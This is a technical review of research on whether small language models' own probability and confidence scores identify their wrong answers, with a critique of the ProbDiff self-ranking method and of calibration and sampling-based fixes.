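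The best evidence that self-scores help separate a small model's right answers from its wrong ones comes from a comparison with trained classifiers. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) measured the average token log-probability of answers from three chat models. Each model answered about 950 questions from MMLU-Pro and 500 from TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers.

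The alternative to using the log-probability was a router, a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the small model will answer correctly. Nguyen trained one for each model on 1,000 labelled examples, while the log-probability required no labels.

| Model | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro AUROC, log-probability | MMLU-Pro AUROC, router | TriviaQA AUROC, log-probability | TriviaQA AUROC, router |
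|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 43.7% | 0.714 | 0.664 | 0.828 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 0.650 | 0.662 | 0.800 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.5% | 0.678 | 0.676 | 0.717 | 0.562 |

On MMLU-Pro, the log-probability clearly beat the router for Qwen and tied with it for the other two models. Nguyen claims in the abstract that a router trained on 1,000 examples never does better than the log-probability. That is slightly too strong, since the router was a little ahead on Llama, and versions trained on 100 or 250 examples were further ahead.

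The difference on TriviaQA is much larger, but the routers were trained only on MMLU-Pro. The result shows that log-probability, unlike the routers, carries over to new kinds of question. A router trained on TriviaQA might have done much better there.

The marking was also imperfect. Claude Opus 4.5 marked 74% to 97% of the MMLU-Pro answers because a simple program could not find the chosen letter. When a second model re-marked 100 answers, the two models disagreed on 13%. Random marking errors pull AUROC toward 0.5, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

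Nguyen's explanation is that models give known facts higher probability than guesses, but how far this holds depends on the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) applied the same score to four other small models on TriviaQA and found AUROCs of 0.78 for Ministral 8B, 0.66 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.63 for Qwen3 4B and 0.50 for Gemma 3 4B.

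Gemma answered 56% of those questions correctly, but its token probabilities did not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. They were more informative on biomedical questions, where the model reached 0.65. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so most of these figures have a standard error of 3 to 5 points.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) reports higher figures for two 3-billion-parameter models on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.89 for Qwen2.5-3B. It used the token margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. But Llama got only 12 of 200 questions right and Qwen only 5, so these figures could easily be far off. Llama-3.2-3B got 64% right in Phillips and colleagues' TriviaQA tests and only 6% in these, probably more because of different prompts or marking rules than different knowledge.

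### Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters

Stated confidence is almost useless for ranking the answers of the smallest models. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, the four models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.53 on ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The larger models were not much better. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51. The highest AUROC among the eleven models was 0.66.

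These models may still have usable token probabilities. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested some of the same models on the same two question sets. For each question, Phalod took the option with the highest average log-probability as the model's answer and measured P(True) for it. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on ARC, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for the model's stated confidence in Shen's experiments.

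Phalod also tested a score that takes less compute, the chosen option's share of the probability given to all the options. For this score, the chosen option was the one with the highest total probability, so the two scores sometimes apply to different answers.

| Model | ARC, P(True) | ARC, share of probability | TruthfulQA, P(True) | TruthfulQA, share of probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
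| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

TinyLlama's P(True) was well below chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA. Rewording the prompt to ask Qwen2.5-1.5B to audit the answer raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

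DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is the largest of the five models, but it judged its own answers on ARC about as badly as TinyLlama did, so parameter count does not explain the pattern. Both models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, close to what random guessing would give. DeepSeek's model learned to reason at length before answering, which this test did not allow. These results suggest that a model needs some ability at the task, in the format used, before it can judge its own answers.

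The high figures on ARC probably overstate how well the model would spot its errors in ordinary use. Qwen2.5-7B was 60% accurate with Phalod's way of choosing answers, but it picked the right letter 88% of the time in Shen's tests. Many of its errors under Phalod's method were therefore on questions it could answer, and P(True) had a good chance of catching them. The errors it makes when answering normally are likely harder for it to spot.

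### Do larger models rank their answers better?

Small models can often tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but there are many exceptions. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) applied the methods of Ren and colleagues to five current models, from Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1. The models wrote free-form answers to questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and the medical entrance exam dataset MedMCQA.

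The smaller models were much less accurate, but their AUROC was not consistently lower. On MMLU, Ministral answered 35% of questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 56%, yet P(True) had an AUROC of 0.67 for Ministral and 0.62 for GPT-4.1. The two models had about the same AUROC on the medical questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's was much higher, at 0.71 compared with 0.57 for Ministral.

The best score also varied by model. For GPT-OSS-120B, P(True) was at chance on all three tests, while the length-averaged log-probability had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74. For GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, the log-probability was the score near chance.

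Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that small models can judge their own answers as reliably as large ones. For each model and test, their main comparison uses whichever of nine scoring methods worked best on the same questions used to report the result. This makes every model look better than it would with a method chosen in advance.

Equal AUROC does not make two models equally safe to use. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width, spaced to give an AUROC of 0.70. If a model is right 60% of the time, about 86% of the top-scoring tenth of its answers will be right. If it is right 20% of the time, as Ministral was on the medical questions, only about 45% of that tenth will be right, because the weaker model has twice as many wrong answers that can reach the top by chance.

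Other results favor larger models. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), AUROC generally improved with model size for four methods. The paper's own method uses how often a model hedges and checks itself while reasoning, and its AUROC rose from 0.77 for Qwen3-4B to 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B. Srey and colleagues also found that larger models were usually better at separating true statements from false ones, although Gemma-4 E4B did better than Gemma-4 12B.

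Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, measured the correlation between sequence log-probability and correctness on six tests, using models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The correlation was stronger where the model was more accurate, for both base and post-trained models. In base models, it was often negative on instruction-following tasks, meaning that more probable responses were less likely to follow the instructions.

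Some of these correlations look stronger than they are. Zenn and Geiping sorted responses by log-probability into ten groups and correlated the group averages. Averaging removes most of the scatter between individual responses, so the correlation can be near-perfect even when log-probability ranks many of them incorrectly.

### Choosing among answers to the same question

The AUROCs above mostly compare answers to different questions. A model could score well just by recognizing which questions are hard, even if it couldn't tell which of its answers to a hard question is right.

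Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the second ability with what they call the generation-verification gap. A model $f$ writes many answers to each question, a model $g$ scores them, and a filter keeps the answers with high scores. The gap is the resulting gain in accuracy:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f \text{ filtered by } g) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is the average accuracy across questions. When a model scores its own answers, $f$ and $g$ are the same. Song and colleagues also tried separate models for the two roles.

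Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question and four are right. If it keeps five answers and three of those are right, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Keeping five at random would give a gap of zero on average.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap. This is the gain on each question divided by the largest gain possible on that question, averaged over all questions. In the example, the largest possible gain is 60 points, so the relative gap is one third.

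Researchers sampled 128 answers to each of 1,320 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, using base models from several families. Some filters scored each answer by the model's probability of "Correct" against "Incorrect", much like P(True). Others had the model reason in writing and then give a mark out of ten or a verdict, or had it compare answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

Song and colleagues write that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B gained nothing from nearly all filtering methods. Their GSM8K figures clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, where six of the eight filters lowered accuracy and the best one added 0.4 points. For Qwen-2 0.5B, three of the four filters based on token probabilities added between 3.4 and 4.6 points, and the fourth lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. For Llama-2 7B, two filters added a little over 2 points, and the rest added less than 1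 point or nothing. These models could sometimes tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but only weakly and only with some filters.

With some filters, the relative gap grew with the model's training compute. When the models scored answers out of ten, the gap rose from 1.6% for Qwen-2 0.5B to 14.3% for the 72B version, and from 0.4% for Llama-2 7B to 12.2% for the 70B version. Filters based on token probabilities were more erratic. Keeping the top-scoring fifth of answers added 7.4 points for Qwen-1.5 7B but subtracted 5.6 for the 14B version.

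Filtering gave almost no gain on factual questions at any model size. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it changed the accuracy of the Qwen-2 models by less than one point, even at 72 billion parameters. A maths solution contains steps that a model can check, but checking a name or a date usually takes the same knowledge as producing it.

This fits with Nguyen's good results on TriviaQA, even though both tests measure factual recall. A low log-probability can be a sign that the model doesn't know the answer, but be of little use for picking the right one from several guesses.

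Zenn and Geiping found the same difference within a single study. Across the questions in a test, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct. Among repeated responses to the same question, probability had no consistent relationship with correctness, although the relationship was stronger when more of the responses were correct. Settings that made a model produce more probable responses did not reliably make it more accurate.

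### Why confident errors get through

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one right and one wrong answer. But a system that withholds uncertain answers gives users only the top-ranked ones, and two models with similar AUROCs can have very different error rates on those answers.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. It gives its 40 highest scores to right answers, but its other 10 right answers score below all the wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.8, and it would make no mistakes if it answered only the 40 questions with the highest scores.

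The second model gives its lowest scores to 40 of its wrong answers, but the other 10 are mixed evenly among the right ones. Its AUROC is 0.9, because right answers score higher in every comparison with the 40 and in half of those with the 10. A threshold that rejects the 40 leaves 60 answers, of which 10 are wrong, an error rate of about 17%. Raising the threshold further doesn't lower that rate, even though this model has the better AUROC, because the remaining errors are evenly spread.

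Phillips and colleagues found this pattern in real models. One of the scores they tested was semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling ten answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how spread out the groups are. If all ten mean the same thing, the score is zero, even if they are all wrong. Many of Qwen3 4B's answers to TriviaQA scored zero, some right and some wrong, and no threshold on the score can separate them.

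For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.81, but it could not bring the error rate below 15% without withholding nearly all the answers. Average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.68, had the same problem.

Phalod's results show that a model can have a respectable AUROC and still be able to answer few questions at a low error rate. With P(True) as the score, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 46% of the ARC questions while keeping its error rate at or below 10%. Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer just under 10% of them, despite an AUROC of 0.77, which would normally count as respectable. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.67 but could answer only 0.3% of the questions within the same error limit, or about two out of 800.

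## Can a model's own probabilities rank it against other models?

A model's own probabilities are a poor guide to whether it is better than another model. Different models' scores are not on the same scale, and a weak model that is confident in its wrong answers can look as good as a strong model that is confidently right. In *Language Models can Evaluate Themselves via Probability Discrepancy*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the scale problem by measuring how much each model's score changes when the model revises its own answer. Their method, ProbDiff, doesn't need correct answers or a second model.

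### How ProbDiff works

Xia and colleagues expect a capable model to give similar answers, with similar log-probabilities, each time it answers the same question. A plot of the log-probabilities of many sampled answers should therefore be nearly flat for a capable model and jagged for one that struggles with the question.

They add an observation from DetectGPT, a method for spotting machine-written text. A model usually gives its own text a higher probability than slightly altered versions of it. Revising an answer should therefore lower its log-probability, by a little if the model is capable and by a lot if it is weak.

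For a question $q$, the model $\alpha$ writes an answer $x$, and the method computes the answer's length-averaged log-probability, $\ell_\alpha(x \mid q)$. (The paper's printed formula leaves out the logarithm, but its text describes an average log-probability.) The model then revises its answer $K$ times to reach $x_K$, and the discrepancy is

$$d(\alpha, q) = \ell_\alpha(x_K \mid q) - \ell_\alpha(x \mid q)$$

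A model's "confidence" is the share of questions for which $d$ is at least −0.05, and the model with the higher confidence ranks higher. A drop of 0.05 lowers the geometric mean of the token probabilities by about 5%, for example from 0.73 to 0.70 for "Charles Darwin".

The revision prompt instructs the model to improve the answer without changing its length much. The model may leave the answer unchanged if it is already good enough.

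### The evidence is thin

Xia and colleagues first checked their hypothesis by asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 80 questions three times. GPT-4's second answer was identical to its first on 26% of the questions and GPT-3.5's on 21%, a difference of four questions. GPT-4's second answers were also more similar to its first, scoring 92.3 against 86.9 for GPT-3.5, but the scores for the third answers were nearly equal, at 90.7 for GPT-4 and 90.3 for GPT-3.5. The test of flatness compared only two models, Yi-34B and WizardLM-70B, on ten questions.

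The main comparison covers four chat models on two sets of open-ended requests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Model | MT-Bench, ProbDiff confidence | MT-Bench, GPT-4's score out of 10 | AlpacaEval, ProbDiff confidence | AlpacaEval, official win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 70B | 20.0% | 7.89 | 5.5% | 16.0% |
| WizardLM 70B | 30.6% | 7.71 | 4.6% | 14.4% |
| Yi 34B | 17.5% | 7.58 | 6.3% | 29.7% |
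| Llama 2 70B | 7.5% | 6.86 | 2.6% | 13.9% |

ProbDiff reproduced the official order on AlpacaEval. On MT-Bench it swapped the top two, putting WizardLM well ahead of Tulu. With only four models, a random order would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the official one, and a 1 in 6 chance of either matching it or differing only by a swap of two adjacent models.

The AlpacaEval result is also imprecise. The confidence figures correspond to 51 of the 805 questions for Yi, 44 for Tulu and 37 for WizardLM. Adjacent models differ by seven questions, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about nine if the models' results are independent. Xia and colleagues had already used Yi and WizardLM on AlpacaEval to illustrate the hypothesis, so ranking those two correctly adds little evidence for it.

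Other experiments compared Qwen-14B-Chat with versions fine-tuned for particular tasks. The model's confidence rose from 4.6% to 91.3% for Czech to English and from 1.1% to 94.0% for German to English after it was trained on translation examples. Xia and colleagues interpret this as improvement, but they report no separate measure of translation quality alongside these figures.

The original model probably wasn't bad at 99% of the German sentences. Dinh and Niehues (2025) point out in *Better Quality Estimation with Boosted Model Probability* that good translations of the same sentence share the available probability, so a low score need not mean low quality. Xia and colleagues themselves note that replacing a word with a synonym can sharply lower the log-probability without making the answer worse. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to settle on one wording, or to return its translation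 unchanged when asked to revise it. Either would raise its confidence even if its translations were no better.

AlignBench, a set of 683 Chinese-language questions in eight categories, allows a more direct check, because GPT-4 and another judge, CritiqueLLM, also graded the answers. The table shows how each score changed after fine-tuning:

| Category | GPT-4, points out of 10 | CritiqueLLM, points out of 10 | ProbDiff, percentage points |
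|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.96 | +1.19 | +29.7 |
| Logical reasoning | +2.46 | +2.70 | +30.5 |
| Role play | +0.69 | +0.96 | +6.9 |
| Fundamental language ability | +0.15 | −0.15 | +27.6 |
| Professional knowledge | −0.01 | −0.32 | +4.8 |
| Advanced Chinese understanding | −0.34 | −1.00 | +13.8 |
| Writing | +0.44 | +0.29 | −10.7 |
| Open-ended questions | +0.15 | +0.11 | −7.9 |

ProbDiff and GPT-4 agree on the direction of change in four of the eight categories, as many as expected by chance. One of the disagreements, on professional knowledge, is weak evidence because GPT-4's score barely changed. GPT-4 is not an independent judge here, since it also generated the fine-tuning examples, but CritiqueLLM agrees with GPT-4 in seven categories and with ProbDiff in only three.

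The result also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0, ProbDiff favors the fine-tuned model in every category, which matches GPT-4's preference in six. With a threshold of −0.1, ProbDiff and GPT-4 agree in three. Xia and colleagues chose −0.05 partly by checking agreement with GPT-4 on these same questions, so the method was not fully independent of a stronger judge.

Changing the revision step also changes the scores. The original Qwen model's overall confidence was 32.2% with the standard settings, 43.8% with a simpler prompt and 12.7% with more random sampling of the revisions. The fine-tuned model stayed ahead overall in all these tests, so ProbDiff may still detect a large change in one model, but scores from different set-ups are not comparable.

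The paper also reports that ProbDiff conflicted with GPT-4 or human raters in only 4% to 6% of cases. Each case compared a model's first answer with its own revision, so these results do not show whether the method can rank two models. The human raters could also mark a revision as neither better nor worse, which probably kept conflicts low.

### A confident wrong answer can get full marks

A flat line in ProbDiff means a model's sampled answers have similar log-probabilities. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will produce that answer almost every time, so its line will be flat whether the answer is right or wrong.

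Suppose an overconfident weak model outputs that Alfred Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*. When prompted to improve the answer, it returns the same words. Then $x_K = x$ and $d = 0$, which is above −0.05, so the wrong answer counts as confident. A model that repeated a wrong answer on every question would have 100% confidence and 0% accuracy. A stronger model that answered correctly but then reworded its answers could get a much lower confidence score.

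This failure is inferred from the formula. Xia and colleagues list two other limitations: changes in length distort the score, and the score shows a trend but not the size of an improvement. How much the failure would distort a real ranking depends on how often weak models return wrong answers unchanged, which the experiments do not measure. Post-training can make the failure more likely by sharpening a model's probabilities, which makes the model more likely to repeat its first choice.

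Another problem is that the threshold has no upper limit. If a first answer is so poor that the model assigns its revision a much higher probability, $d$ is large and positive, and the question still counts in the model's favor. This does not fit the hypothesis that able models are the ones whose answers hardly change in probability.

### What changes if a stronger model supplies the probabilities?

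The generator could still write and revise the answer while a stronger judge $J$ supplied the probabilities:

$$d_J(q) = \ell_J(x_K \mid q) - \ell_J(x \mid q)$$

This score measures whether the revision makes the answer more probable under the judge. In the invented example below, the judge gives "Charles Darwin" an average log-probability of −0.1 and "Alfred Wallace" −3.0. In each row, the generator gives its own first answer an average log-probability 1.2 higher than the alternative's.

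| First answer | Revised answer | Change, generator's probabilities | Change, judge's probabilities | Judge's score for the revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | Wallace | 0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Wallace | Darwin | −1.2 | +2.9 | −0.1 |
| Darwin | Darwin | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Darwin | Wallace | −1.2 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Scoring with the generator's probabilities penalizes correcting a mistake as much as making one. Using the judge's probabilities instead distinguishes the two if the judge knows the answer. But an unchanged answer still scores 0, whether it is right or wrong, because its probability is subtracted from itself, whichever model supplies it.

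A stronger judge therefore doesn't fix ProbDiff as long as the score is a difference. It would also rank a model that makes mistakes and corrects them above one that is right the first time. The last column avoids both problems by using the judge's log-probability for the answer itself. This is the idea behind cross-model perplexity, and it makes the revision unnecessary.

Differences in a second model's likelihood are easier to interpret when the evaluator controls the edit. *LLM-based NLG Evaluation* (2024) describes DeltaScore, which alters one aspect of a story and measures how much the story's likelihood changes. In ProbDiff, the generator chooses the edit, so nobody knows in advance whether it should improve or worsen the answer. *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024) warns that a judge's likelihood also depends on superficial wording.

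### Are more confident models better?

Later experiments have tested the broader idea behind ProbDiff, that a more confident model is a better one. Training runs are useful for this because versions of the same model share a tokenizer. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models became more accurate at maths as training made them more confident.

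A model's confidence can rise while its accuracy falls. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, studied a method called Intuitor, which rewards a model for self-certainty, a measure of how far its next-token probabilities are from uniform. Between steps 30 and 80 of one training run, Qwen3-1.7B's self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on a maths test fell from 73.4% to zero. Ranking the two versions by self-certainty would put the less accurate one first. *Less Data Approximates More* (2026) also found that, of the training methods it compared, the one with the highest final self-certainty had the lowest accuracy.

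These runs rewarded confidence directly, so they probably exaggerate how badly confidence would rank ordinarily trained models. Among existing models, confidence is loosely related to ability. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the lowest average next-token entropy that each of eight models reached on unlabelled text. Models with lower entropy, meaning more confident predictions, tended to score higher on three benchmarks, but only one of the three correlations was statistically significant. Entropy also fell as parameter count rose, with a correlation of −0.85, so it may mostly reflect size. Mistral-7B had the second-lowest entropy of the eight but scored slightly below a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU-Pro.

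The same rule gives inconsistent results for image classifiers. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) tested choosing the classifier with the lowest entropy alongside five other selection rules, and this choice gave the best result on one task and the worst on another.

Confidence signals also seem least informative in weak models. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that signals computed without labels tracked performance much less closely in less capable models. Plaut and colleagues found that a chat model's top probability separated right answers from wrong ones better when the model was more accurate.

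Some labelled answers can help turn a model's probabilities into an estimate of its accuracy. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) trained a classifier for each of nine models to predict from token entropies and similar signals whether an answer was right. After training on two sets of science and maths questions, the classifiers estimated each model's accuracy on eight other sets. The average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The estimates could be good even when the classifier barely separated right answers from wrong ones, because errors on individual answers cancelled out in the average. Such estimates could show where a model is weak, but their errors are too large to rank models with similar accuracy.

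### Ranking models without their own answers

Probabilities rank models much better when all the models score the same text and none of them wrote it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, collected recent web pages, code and maths papers and measured how well 31 models predicted them. They used bits per character:

$$\text{BPC} = \frac{-\log_2 p(X)}{\text{number of characters in } X}$$

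Dividing by characters instead of tokens makes the scores comparable across tokenizers. Lower scores are better, and their correlation with average benchmark scores was about −0.95 in each of the three areas. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, found a logarithmic rather than linear relationship for code, which would still put the models in the same order.

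A model cannot improve this score by repeating its own mistakes, because it has to predict words that somebody else chose. Being sure of the wrong next word makes the score worse. Text written by a strong model may be an easier test. In *Landscape of Thoughts* (2025), Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters all had perplexities between 1.4 and 2.0 on the same reasoning text, which the 70-billion-parameter model wrote.

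Huang and colleagues tested mainly base models, because fine-tuned models are no longer trained to predict arbitrary text. Their method is therefore less suited to chat models, which are the most likely to be overconfident. It also does not check answers to particular questions.

Another way to rank models without labels is to have them judge one another. *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2024) compares models in groups of three and repeatedly drops the worst. *CoEval* (2026) uses a panel of models and gives more weight to questions that separate the candidates and to judges that agree with the panel. Its ranking of 13 models had a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking by accuracy, compared with 0.88 for a simple average of the judges' scores. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Llama-3.2-1B, so many of the differences in ability were large. Models closer in ability would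 be harder to rank.

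## Can self-scoring be repaired without a second model?

Without a second model, it is fairly easy to match a generator's confidence to its accuracy by relabelling its scores, for example by turning every 0.9 into 0.3. Finding out which of its answers are wrong is much harder, because that requires information the original scores lack. The generator can supply some of that information through repeated answers, rearranged questions or its internal activity, but the evidence that this exposes its confident errors is mixed.

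### Relabelling the scores

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling convert each confidence into a new one, using a formula fitted to answers that somebody has already marked. For a single confidence $c$, both work on the log-odds, $\text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which are positive when $c$ is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant, while Platt scaling multiplies them by one constant and adds another:

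$$\hat{c}_{\text{temp}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right) \qquad \hat{c}_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Suppose a model's confidence is always 0.9 (log-odds of 2.20), but it is right 30% of the time. Raising $T$ lowers the confidence toward 0.5 but never below it. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -3.04$ lowers the confidence to 0.3, which matches the model's accuracy.

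In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen proves that relabelling with a strictly increasing formula leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC depends only on which answer has the better score in each pair of one right and one wrong answer. A strictly increasing formula gives the higher of two scores the higher new score and keeps equal scores equal, so every comparison comes out as before. Both formulas above are strictly increasing if $T$ and $a$ are positive. (Temperature scaling can reorder questions with several answer options, but here each answer has only one number to scale.)

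The same argument applies to abstaining. Any cutoff on the new scores keeps exactly the answers that some cutoff on the old scores would have kept. A system that answers half the questions will therefore have the same error rate with either set of scores.

Shen's other result is that temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model whose confidence is always above one half while its accuracy is below one half:

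1. A confidence above one half has positive log-odds.
2. Dividing a positive number by a positive $T$ gives a positive number, so every new confidence is still above one half.
3. The average new confidence is therefore above one half too.
4. ECE is at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfident and underconfident bins do not cancel out in it.
5. ECE is therefore greater than one half minus the accuracy, whatever the value of $T$.

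Shen fitted the formulas to stated confidence on 200 marked questions per task, then tested them on other questions. The floor in this table is one half minus the accuracy:

| Model and test | Raw ECE | Floor for temperature scaling | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 0.687 | 0.245 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.631 | 0.276 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
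| Llama3.2-1B, TruthfulQA | 0.539 | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.073 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.412 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.116 | 0.495 |

In eight of the 22 combinations of model and test, the best temperature was 100, the highest the search allowed. Shen writes that the resulting errors came within one percentage point of the floor, but this is true of five of the eight, and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it. Platt scaling usually did better, though not for Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA.

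The floor of one half applies to a single confidence figure. When temperature scaling acts on the token probabilities for four options, a high temperature pushes each probability toward 25%, so the scaling can calibrate a model that is only guessing.

Gemma3-1B's scores have an AUROC of 0.516, so after Platt scaling they give users little information beyond the fact that the model is right about a quarter of the time.

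Shen also tested whether calibrated scores could support a guarantee on the error rate. For each cutoff, the procedure counts the errors among the marked answers that score above it and calculates a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate, corrected for trying several cutoffs. A model may answer on its own only if that limit is within the permitted error rate.

With 20% errors permitted, only three of the 22 combinations passed. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the questions with an error rate of 8.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% with an error rate of 10.8%. Both models were accurate enough on ARC to answer nearly everything, so their confidence scores contributed little. Qwen2.5-14B could also answer 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, and its confidence scores helped there, since its error rate was 14.2% on those questions and 21.5% on the whole test.

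No model passed when the permitted error rate was 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few. A model with 16 errors in 200 has an observed error rate of 8%, but the upper confidence limit on its true error rate is about 12%, even without the correction.

The guarantee also holds only for questions like the marked ones. When Shen applied cutoffs calibrated on ARC to TruthfulQA without recalibrating, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

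### Sampling several answers

Two scores measure how far a generator's repeated answers to a question agree. Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer. The other is semantic entropy, described earlier. For $K$ samples that fall into $M$ groups by meaning, *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula as

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\text{samples in group } k}{K}$$

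Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. A separate language-inference model usually checks this, so semantic entropy uses a second model, but only to compare the answers with each other. If seven of ten samples name Darwin, two name Wallace and one names Lamarck, the self-consistency is 0.7 and the semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten name the same person, the self-consistency is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0.

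Neither method needs labelled answers, and both can improve on a model's stated confidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.2-3B on 2,000 questions from GSM8K, MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. Self-consistency over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.510 for stated confidence.

Both methods fail when every sample repeats the same mistake, as semantic entropy did on some of Qwen3 4B's answers to TriviaQA. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's default answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when a model's answers to a question all have the same meaning, they are wrong nearly half the time.

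Drawing more samples does not solve this problem. If a generator assigns a total probability of 0.98 to a wrong answer, ten samples will all give that answer about 82% of the time, and further samples only give a more precise estimate of that probability.

Sampling temperature also matters. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Mistral made more high-certainty errors at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, because a lower temperature makes the most likely answer even more likely.

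### Asking again with the options in a different order

Changing the question slightly tests whether the generator's answer depends on something irrelevant. An earlier example presented the generator's answer as the user's, which reduces its bias toward its own answers. For multiple-choice questions, a simple change is to reorder the options.

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, compared this with a second opinion from a quantized copy of the model. Quantized copies store each weight with fewer bits, and people who run small models on their own computers often use them. An ensemble would require additional, separately trained models, but a quantized copy comes from the same weights. Khan and T had an 8-bit copy answer each question, then measured how much probability a 6-bit copy assigned to that answer. In the other test, the 8-bit copy read the question again with every option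 shifted by one place.

They used 8,398 questions from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and measured AUROC on half of them:

| Score | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Probability from the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Probability after moving the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |
| First-answer confidence and moved options, combined | 0.742 | 0.815 |

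The 6-bit copy added almost nothing, because it tended to have low confidence on the same questions as the original. For Qwen3-0.6B, the rank correlation between its score and the entropy was 0.83, compared with 0.47 for the score from moving the options. Lower-precision copies were worse. One measure of disagreement with a 3-bit copy had an AUROC of 0.41, because the copy disagreed most with answers the original gave with high confidence. Quantization itself also showed no sign of being useful, since adding random noise of a similar size to the weights worked about as well.

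Moving the options caught some confident errors. On the third of questions where Qwen3-0.6B was most certain, it got 29.5% wrong. Within that third, moving the options separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for the 6-bit copy.

In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.972 to a wrong answer about what characterizes a developed country. The 6-bit copy gave the same answer 0.961, but moving the options lowered its probability to 0.294. Moving the options can also raise false alarms. It lowered the probability of a right answer about a boy making breakfast from 0.829 to 0.295.

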